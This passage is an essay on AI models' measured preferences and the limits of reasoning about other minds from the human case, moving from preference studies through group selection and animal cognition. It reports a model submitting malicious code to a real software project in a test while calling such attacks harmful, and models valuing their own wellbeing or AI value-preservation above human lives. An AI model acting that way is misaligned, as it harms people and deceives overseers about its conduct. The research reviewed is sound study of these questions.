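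Even if people made the same choices, their reasons might differ from the models'. Wang and colleagues consider tedium aversion surprising, because companies train models to do dull work, and they suggest that it emerged without anybody intending it. But longer lists also give a model more chances to make a mistake, which is a reason to avoid them that has nothing to do with boredom. If a model gets each conversion right 99% of the time, it will complete a list of 80 without a mistake about 45% of the time (0.99^80), but a list of 160 only about 20% of the time. A metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model rewarded in training for correct answers could therefore learn to prefer short lists when a checker can mark every item.

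The leisure questions have a similar problem. A question that invites the kind of writing the models produce by default may just be easy for them. Their free writing was also very uniform. Another model labelled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The same models' choices varied more when they had free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, for instance, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The models may have written contemplative essays less because they love contemplation than because they share an idea of how an essay on any subject should sound.

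These choices come closer to revealed preferences than survey answers do, because the models had to begin the work they chose. It is less clear that they had to live with the consequences. Picking the long list would give a person a dull afternoon, but nobody knows whether having to write a longer answer matters to a model.

### Pet parrots and exchange rates

*AI Revealed Preferences* partly responds to *Utility Engineering* (2025), an influential study in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The study used 500 outcomes, ranging from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Larger models agreed more with one another and made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third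 to the first. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "have already emerged in AIs".

"Utility Engineering" also reports some disturbing preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper notes that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked outright.

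To get such rates, they fitted a curve for each kind of good:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, for example, and U is the utility that the model's choices imply. Suppose a is 1 for American lives, and one Japanese life has a utility 2.3 higher than one American life. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^2.3, or about 10, American lives. With a gap of 1.6 the number would be about 5, and with a gap of 3.0 it would be about 20. Fairly small changes in a model's preferences can therefore produce very different reported ratios.

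Critics doubt that numbers like these reflect the model rather than how the question was asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings they tried to replicate did not hold up when they let a model say that it was indifferent. Without that option, a weak preference can look like a strong one, since someone who barely cares which mug they get may still take the blue one every time. Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

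*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested five models with similar questions during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times the rate in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was asked to compare preventing changes to an AI's values with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. It ranked protecting the AI's values higher for six of the regions when writing a school essay, but for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post or answering a plain question.

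The format of a question can matter even more. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models in five formats about 15 outcomes that might affect an AI, such as shutdown, free time and memory loss. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In others, it could collect more points by accepting more of something, and Hung recorded where it stopped. Three models gave too many unusable answers to include in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. Only the models' attitudes to human oversight were consistent enough across formats to meet the usual standard for judging an individual case.

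Almost every model ranks saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt, as most people would, and this broad order holds across contexts. The finer preferences that would give a model its own character are much less stable. The evidence that models share human values is therefore strongest on questions where almost everyone agrees.

A stable ranking may also do little to motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), scores fitted to the choices of seven models correctly predicted 94% of further choices. But according to Wang and colleagues, the researchers found no reliable effect when they offered preferred outcomes as incentives to do a task better. A person who badly wanted world peace would presumably try harder if a better score could bring it about. Perhaps the models were already performing as well as they could, or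 perhaps they treated the outcomes as hypothetical.

Mazeika and colleagues had no general human baseline either. For politics, they compared models with another model's imitations of politicians. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied their method to teaching, a subject on which he could also consult people. GPT-5.1 compared 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach, and 23 experts rated the principles behind them. Where the experts agreed, the model's preferences largely matched theirs, for example that an AI should encourage critical thinking. The experts were split on emotional matters. When Autenrieth asked them about emotional support, only 6% wanted an AI to provide it directly rather than refer the learner to a human or do whichever suited the situation. GPT-5.1 nevertheless gave emotional responsiveness a high priority. Contested questions may be the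 best place to look for preferences that come from somewhere other than human consensus, such as a company's wish for a friendly product, because there is no consensus for the model to copy.

### Good advice about a bouncy castle

Studies of social values also find that AI models are close to the human average. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, including benevolence, tradition and power. They then gave the models thousands of everyday dilemmas from Reddit, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. They also tested 55 people and excluded eight who were not attentive enough, leaving 47.

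| Comparison | Correlation between value profiles |
|---|---|
| Two models, in the dilemmas | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Two people | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| Average model and average person, in the questionnaire | 0.91 |
| Average model and average person, in the dilemmas | 0.99 |
| A model's questionnaire and its choices in the dilemmas | 0.32 on average |
| A person's questionnaire and their choices in the dilemmas | 0.41 on average |

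The models agreed closely with one another in both tests, but their stated values were a poor guide to their choices, as were people's.

The people in the study differed from one another more than the models did, partly because of chance. Each person answered about 107 dilemmas, and any one value was an option in about 43 of them, so a person's score for a value could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions, which reduces that error to between one and two points. When people saw the same dilemma twice, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time. People surely do differ in their values, but less than their scores in the study suggest.

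The dilemmas may also measure good sense more than values. In one, a parent's former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The parent could demand to be consulted about all future plans, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the boy's fun, or remind the former partner of family traditions. Many people would suggest the meeting, whatever their values. If the options for one value tend to contain the most sensible advice, anyone who gives sensible advice will seem to hold that value. This could explain both the correlation of 0.99 and the weak link with the questionnaire.

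Nobody in the study had to act on an answer. When models work on their own with tools, their actions can depart much further from what they say. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project in a test, but often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" when models act as autonomous agents, and that models that score well on moral judgment can behave destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure.

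A model may express human values without being moved by them, like an ethics professor who gives excellent advice but doesn't follow it. Most people who condemn theft feel some reluctance to steal, which we know partly because we feel it ourselves. We have no such inside knowledge of a model, so its condemnation of theft is good evidence that it understands the value but rather weak evidence that it cares about it.

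### Copying, similar training or convergence

Models could agree with people and with one another because they learned to imitate the same human text, because companies gave them similar post-training (the training that follows text prediction), or because of convergence.

Mazeika and colleagues favour the shared text as an explanation. Models readily copy human preferences when they see them. In an experiment described in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models read that people had chosen 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", two invented currencies. People might have done so simply because 28 is more than 26. The models still leaned strongly towards options in Tenits, though less so as this became more expensive. ChatGPT-4o's explanation in every case was that people preferred Tenits. The models were copying from their instructions rather than their training, but the experiment shows that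 they can adopt a preference on very little evidence that people hold it.

Models trained on human text can give less varied answers than the people who wrote it. Suppose 60% of writers prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee. A model that always gives the most likely answer will choose tea every time, so ten such models will all agree on a question that divided the writers. Huang and colleagues used settings that make models give their most likely answer. They also tried more random settings with four models and found no significant difference, so the settings alone don't explain the agreement. Post-training may already have made one answer far more likely than the rest.

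Post-training is the obvious explanation for preferences that suit a cautious company, such as avoiding obscene questions and ethical verdicts. It can change what a model prefers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes an experiment that applied five kinds of post-training, with different mixtures of data, to base models, which have only learned to predict text. The models then expressed stronger preferences on questions that the training had covered than on those it had not. This doesn't establish that post-training explains the agreement among commercial models, whose makers rarely publish the details of that training.

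Two of the models Hung tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and another company's Hermes, share a base model but were post-trained differently. If preferences came mostly from the text used to train the base model, their profiles should have been similar. Their correlation was only 0.05, while Llama's correlation with DeepSeek, which has a different base, was 0.60. This suggests that post-training matters more, but Hermes gave usable answers to just 37% of the questions, and its profile didn't match any other model's well either. Hung acknowledges that a profile that is mostly noise would give the same result.

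Convergence has the least direct support, though avoiding long lists to avoid errors would be an example of it. Supporters could also cite the finding in Mazeika and colleagues' study that more capable models agree more closely, but copying predicts this too. The best students of a textbook give the most similar answers because they make the fewest mistakes about what it says.

### Training eight models to find out

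An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one influence at a time. Take tedium aversion. Researchers would train models from scratch, varying three things:

- The text would be either ordinary human writing or an altered version in which people adore sorting lists and groan at the thought of writing a metaphor.
- Post-training would either include people's ratings of the model's answers or leave them out.
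- In practice tasks, a long list would either earn nothing if a single item was wrong or earn credit for each correct item.

There are eight combinations, so the experiment needs at least eight models, and preferably several of each to allow for luck. Every model would then choose between short and long tasks, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| If tedium aversion comes mainly from | Altering the text | Leaving out people's ratings | Giving credit for each item |
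|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human text | Reverses it | Changes little | Changes little |
| Post-training on people's ratings | Changes little | Removes it | Changes little |
| Convergence on avoiding errors | Changes little | Changes little | Weakens it |

Suppose models trained on ordinary text choose the short version 30 percentage points more often for tedious work than for creative work, while models trained on altered text choose it 10 points less often for tedious work than for creative work. If the other two changes each move the result by only 2 points, the models learned this preference mostly from human writing. If all three changes have large effects, the preference has several sources, which seems quite likely.

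Given what Hung found, the researchers should use several question formats and ask people to make the same choices and do the same work. They should also give some models an incentive to pick the tedious task, to see how much they would give up to avoid it. If a small incentive were enough to change a model's choice, its avoidance of the task would hardly count as a preference.

The main difficulty is that training eight large models from scratch would be very expensive. Small models would be cheap to train, but Mazeika and colleagues found that consistent preferences appear mainly in larger ones, and Trhlik and colleagues left out models with fewer than about eight billion parameters for this reason. A cheaper first step would be to repeat Hung's comparison with many pairs of models that give usable answers. Some pairs would share a base model and differ in post-training, and others would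 have different base models and the same post-training. This would separate the influence of training text from that of post-training, but it would provide little evidence about convergence, because every base model would still have learned from people.

A similar experiment could test taste. Many European writers before the eighteenth century described mountains as ugly and frightening. Researchers could train a model only on these writers' work and ask it about descriptions of scenery. If it disliked the Alps, it would probably have copied the taste of its sources. Admiration would be surprising, and would be some evidence that admiration for mountains doesn't come only from what writers said about them.

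Researchers could test convergence most cleanly by training agents without human text, photographs or ratings, in simulated worlds with different bodies and tasks, and looking for preferences that keep reappearing. They would have to avoid tasks that build in the answer, as would happen if every world rewarded sharing. If agents in many different worlds kept sharing after it was no longer rewarded, this would be better evidence about aliens than any amount of agreement among language models trained on the same books.

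## When does reasoning from our own case mislead us about other minds?

Most people will form an opinion about aliens or AI without waiting for experiments like these. They will imagine themselves in the other's place and ask what they would want, as they do with one another. Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018), in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, describe a widespread feeling that anthropomorphism is a mild vice that educated adults should avoid, though they defend a constructive form of it. Anthropomorphism is also a method of prediction, so we can judge it by how often its predictions are right.

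### Borrowing your own brain

You can guess in a second that a colleague will be angry if you insult her work in a meeting, although nobody could calculate this from her nerve cells. Yudkowsky's *Humans in Funny Suits* (Read the Sequences) explains that you do this by setting up your own brain to imitate hers, which he calls "empathic inference". You don't have to share her opinions. You can work out how someone who thinks you are godless scum might treat you by imagining that you shared that belief.

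Suppose that what she does depends on her situation s, her beliefs b, and the mental machinery f that turns these into feelings and actions:

what she does = f_her(s, b)

what you predict = f_you(s, b)

When you predict someone's response by imagining yourself in her place, you can correct your assumptions about her situation and beliefs by learning more about her. But if her mind works differently from yours, knowing everything about her situation and beliefs won't fix the prediction. People who say they never assume others are like them usually mean that they adjust for differences in belief.

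Yudkowsky argues that humans have much the same mental machinery because they reproduce sexually. A complicated mental mechanism needs many genes that work together, and each child gets a new mixture. If a mechanism needs the right versions of ten separate genes, and a child has a one-half chance of inheriting each, only one child in 1,024 will have it. If each chance is 99%, about 90% will. So a complicated mechanism can become common only when almost everyone carries its parts.

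This argument applies better to basic emotions such as fear and anger than to tastes, which depend heavily on experience. People often disagree about how beautiful the same picture is, so our own case can be a poor guide even to other humans' tastes.

The argument also gives no reason to expect two species to have similar minds. Members of an alien species that reproduces sexually may be much like one another and nothing like us. Yudkowsky asks whether aliens that swapped small pieces of genetic material, as bacteria do, would even be like one another.

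Science-fiction fans use the phrase "humans in funny suits" for aliens with human minds. Even a creature made of crystal counts if she thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century. Yudkowsky found the buttoned-up Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* more alien than most aliens on television. He expects an angry screen alien to make the human facial expression for anger.

Film-makers have practical reasons for making aliens humanlike, since they have to hire human actors and audiences have to follow the plot. Their films, like the monsters on the magazine covers, are therefore weak evidence of what the writers believed about aliens. But a viewer who has seen hundreds of fictional aliens, almost all with human minds, may come to think of a human mind as the normal kind.

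Yudkowsky also imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers. Funnier jokes wouldn't help it, just as speaking English more loudly doesn't help someone who doesn't know the language. He advises against pitying the alien, because "you've never antled". "Antle" is his invented verb for some pleasure that humans lack. We can't discover such pleasures through empathic inference, because we leave them out when we put ourselves in the alien's place.

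### Flour beetles and foxes

Natural selection is a good test of reasoning from our own case, because it produces designs that look purposeful without having a mind. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards noted that most animal populations could eat all their food but don't. He proposed what biologists call group selection, in which animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group, and groups that fail to do so die out.

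A model that John Maynard Smith published in 1964 shows why such restraint has trouble evolving. Mice live in haystacks, and a single mated female founds each colony. Aggressive mice keep breeding when food runs short, while timid mice hold back. The aggressive version of the gene is dominant, and in any haystack that contains it, the timid version eventually disappears. Suppose half the copies in the whole population are timid. A female and her mate carry four copies between them, so the chance that all four are timid is:

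(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

The timid version survives only in those haystacks. For its share to stay at one half, each of them must send out 15 times as many mice as an aggressive haystack. If its share has already fallen to a fifth, each must send out 156 times as many. Wynne-Edwards objected that the model's assumptions were unrealistic. Milder assumptions make restraint easier to evolve, but Read the Sequences' *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* points out that real predators often breed until their prey runs out and their own numbers crash.

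In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created group selection in the laboratory by keeping red flour beetles in separate groups and counting the adults in each. In one treatment he founded the next set of groups from those with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most. He kept the members of a chosen group together instead of mixing them with beetles from other groups. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

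In Yudkowsky's account, the adult beetles in the small groups evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". A kind-hearted observer might guess instead that they had learned to have fewer young.

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Read the Sequences, 2008) uses the beetles to explain how such predictions go wrong. If your tribe were about to run short of food, you might propose that each couple have only one child. You wouldn't propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat the neighbours' daughters, and you probably wouldn't even think of it. A human brain searches for plans that rank high by human standards. This saves a great deal of time when the brain is choosing what to do, but it is a bad way to predict a process that doesn't rank plans by those standards.

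Yudkowsky thinks people start from the outcome they like and then look for reasons why evolution would produce it too. Hardly anyone would argue openly that evolution will restrain breeding because they would do so themselves. Human preferences need not appear in the finished argument, so checking its steps may not reveal where the conclusion came from. A better check is to ask whether the person making the argument considered any ugly way of reaching the same result.

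Wade's results are more mixed than in Yudkowsky's account. On average, adults in the groups selected for small size ate *fewer* eggs and larvae than adults in the control groups. But these groups differed greatly. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, others took longer to develop, and others laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that a population can stay small in many ways. His results don't seem to support Yudkowsky's detail about female larvae.

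Later descriptions also differ. Goldsby and colleagues say cannibalism was higher when the smaller groups founded the next generation, while *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* attributes the evolved differences in beetle numbers to larvae eating eggs. So cannibalism clearly mattered, but some of the cannibals were larvae.

Laying fewer eggs is close to the restraint Wynne-Edwards had in mind, so people guessed one of the real outcomes but were wrong to expect it everywhere. Wade also selected directly for small groups, whereas Wynne-Edwards meant groups that avoided starvation. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook unpleasant solutions, but it didn't test Wynne-Edwards's theory of wild populations.

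Group selection can also produce results that humans like. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, written by an advocate of the idea, describes how the animal breeder William Muir tried to breed caged hens to lay more eggs. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell. The best layers had done well by bullying their cage-mates, and after six generations the hens were plucking and killing one another. When he instead bred from every hen in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% in six generations and the hens were peaceful.

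Most people would probably have bred from the best individual layers, so here too intuition fails, this time by missing the kinder method. A cage produces many eggs only if the hens leave one another alone, but a group of beetles can stay small without any kindness. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists twelve sets of laboratory experiments on group selection, all of which produced a significant response. But he calls group selection a dismal failure as an explanation for why wild populations limit their own numbers.

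### Morgan's dog and the gorilla at Brookfield Zoo

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. His terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this by trial and error, poking his head through the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

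Morgan's canon is often a sensible precaution, but used alone it can never reveal a higher ability when a simpler explanation also fits the animal's behaviour. We would choose the simpler explanation whether or not the animal had the ability. Morgan later made clear that he would accept the higher explanation if there was independent evidence that the animal was capable of it.

The primatologist de Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, argues that scientists often err in the other direction through what he calls anthropodenial, a failure to see how much other animals are like humans, or how much humans are like other animals. His main example is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. When a three-year-old boy fell about 20 feet into her enclosure in 1996, she picked him up, held him in her lap, patted his back, and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that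 her maternal instinct was confused, since people had raised her and taught her mothering with a stuffed toy. De Waal replies that she was carrying her own baby on her back and was unlikely to mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla. He adds that nobody would raise such doubts about a person who rescued a dog.

De Waal and Morgan both appeal to simplicity, but Morgan's canon favours the explanation that credits the animal with the simplest mental abilities, while de Waal favours the one that needs the fewest separate evolutionary origins. If humans and gorillas both comfort the injured, they could have inherited one mechanism from a common ancestor. If humans do it out of sympathy and gorillas for some unrelated reason, similar behaviour must have evolved twice.

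This argument is strong for apes, which share a recent ancestor with us and have nearly the same senses. It is weaker for more distant species. De Waal mentions the star-nosed mole, which explores the mud with 22 fleshy tentacles around its nostrils and whose experience we can barely imagine. The argument gives no support for interpreting an alien in human terms.

The psychologist Wynne thinks even careful anthropomorphism is a mistake. He says that reviving it "risks bringing back the dirty bathwater as we rescue the baby". De Waal acknowledges some of the danger, but thinks we should use our resemblance to animals to form hypotheses we can test. For example, if a chimpanzee seems to give a false alarm to distract others while it steals food, researchers can work out what evidence would show that it meant to deceive them.

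Reasoning from our own case can lead us to right or wrong conclusions about other minds. It can mislead us about rhesus monkeys, which bare their teeth to signal submission when another monkey intimidates them. Primatologists who have watched these monkeys for many hours know this, but to most people the monkeys look as if they are smiling.

The evidence for a human-like interpretation is stronger when animals appear to comfort each other. De Waal had seen chimpanzees put an arm around the victim of an attack and pat its back, but this was an observation, not an experiment. In 2016 James Burkett, de Waal and others reported an experiment on prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. The researchers gave one vole mild electric shocks out of its partner's sight, then put the two back together. The partner groomed the shocked vole more than it did after a separation without shocks.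 Voles didn't do this for strangers, and a drug that blocked oxytocin's effects in one part of the brain stopped the extra grooming.

These results make it unlikely that voles groom any stressed animal they meet. They also suggest that the behaviour involves a hormone that helps form bonds in humans and chimpanzees. But the vole might be grooming its partner to relieve its own distress, so "comfort" describes the behaviour well but only perhaps the feeling.

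Rhesus monkeys are much more closely related to us than voles are, but the human-like interpretation failed for the monkey and mostly held up for the vole. Kinship affects how plausible a guess is at first, but we still have to test it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*, de Waal believes "there are no human emotions that don't have a parallel in animal emotions", but two examples, or even twenty, can't establish a claim that general.

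### Is it better if an AI is like us?

Morgan's canon and de Waal's argument are both less helpful when the other mind is a language model. Suppose a model writes that it feels lonely. It was trained on text by many people who wrote the same thing, so copying is enough to explain the sentence. We would deny the loneliness if we applied the canon, but copying would explain the sentence equally well if the model were lonely. De Waal's argument doesn't help either, because the model didn't inherit anything from an ancestor that felt lonely. What the model writes about its feelings is weak evidence both for and against them.

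Studying how an AI works inside might give us better evidence, but even an AI that thinks like us could be hard to predict. If an AI can do almost anything a skilled person can, and solves problems in much the same way as a human brain, we have some chance of understanding it by imagining ourselves in its place. However, software is easy to copy and speed up. If one copy developed a useful habit of thought, ten thousand others could have it immediately. The AI might therefore soon become far more capable than the people trying to predict it.

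If an AI works very differently from us, we can't use our own minds as a model of it. When you see a colleague carry an empty coffee cup towards the kitchen, you know what she is doing because the cup means much the same to both of you, and you share the other wants and beliefs that make sense of her plan. The AI's plans would have a different background. We could still learn its habits by watching, but they would be a poor guide to what it does in a new kind of situation.

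Being able to understand an AI by analogy with ourselves wouldn't make it kind, since people with ordinary human brains have deceived and enslaved one another. A system unlike us can also be easy to predict. Stockfish works nothing like a human grandmaster, but anyone can predict that it will beat one. Biologists got better at predicting natural selection when they stopped imagining what they would do and turned to algebra and experiments. Some behaviour is predictable whatever happens inside the system, for instance because a contract has to be kept or a proof has to be valid.

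AI systems will probably resemble us in some respects and not in others, and it is easy to assume the more abstract resemblances without noticing. Most readers would hesitate to say that an AI must feel fear, but fewer would hesitate to say that it must begin with a rough plan and fill in the details, even though they know this way of working mainly from watching humans. There may be good reasons to expect an AI to work this way, such as efficiency, but our familiarity with it is not a good reason.

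For systems trained on human text, predictions from the human case should work best on subjects that people write about constantly, and when the system only has to answer in words. They should be less reliable on subjects people rarely write about, or when the system has to act. Abe and colleagues' 2026 study of pictures fits the expected difference between subjects. Someone who predicted the models' beauty scores from human averages would have ranked the pictures about right, but guessed scores about a point too low. The same person would have done badly at predicting where in the body the models claimed to feel beauty.

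Engländer and colleagues' 2026 study examined how models act. Anyone who put themselves in a model's place would have expected it to use a command that was supposed to solve its chore completely, but the models usually didn't. Neither study set out to test this method of prediction, and the second had no human participants, but together they suggest that a model can sound human when it discusses a sunset and still ignore an obvious shortcut.

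### Before trusting the guess

Someone who wants to predict another mind from the human case can guard against the worst mistakes by writing down answers to three questions before looking at the evidence:

1. What exactly is the trait? "Friendship" could mean keeping allies, feeling affection, or being kind to outsiders.
2. How could this mind have acquired it? The possible routes are common descent, convergence and copying, and each depends on facts about the mind's history.
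3. What would we see if the trait were absent?

The last question matters because much of the behaviour that looks like evidence would happen anyway. Suppose you think it equally likely that an alien trader is loyal for its own sake or merely calculating. While others are watching, a loyal trader deals honestly 99% of the time and a calculating one 95%. If you see it deal honestly, the probability that it is loyal rises only to:

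0.99/(0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

Now suppose the trader believes that nobody could ever find out. A loyal one would still deal honestly 90% of the time, but a calculating one only 10%. One honest deal raises the probability of loyalty from 50% to 90%, and one dishonest deal lowers it to 10%. (All these figures are invented.)

| Prediction | Possible route | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee hugs its friend because the friend is upset | Common descent | It hugs calm friends just as often |
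| An alien trader values loyalty for its own sake | Convergence, if its ancestors chose their partners | It cheats when it thinks nobody can find out |
| A language model dislikes tedious work | Copying, or its later training | It stops avoiding long lists when mistakes no longer matter |
| An AI that has only ever solved puzzles alone wants a friend | None that anyone has identified | It ignores other agents unless they help with the puzzle |

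If nobody can name a route to the predicted outcome, as in the last row, the prediction probably reflects the preferences of the person making it. The early group selectionists did name a route, but they stopped at the first solution they liked. If they had asked how a population could stay small without restraining its breeding, they might have thought of beetles that lay as many eggs as before and then eat them.
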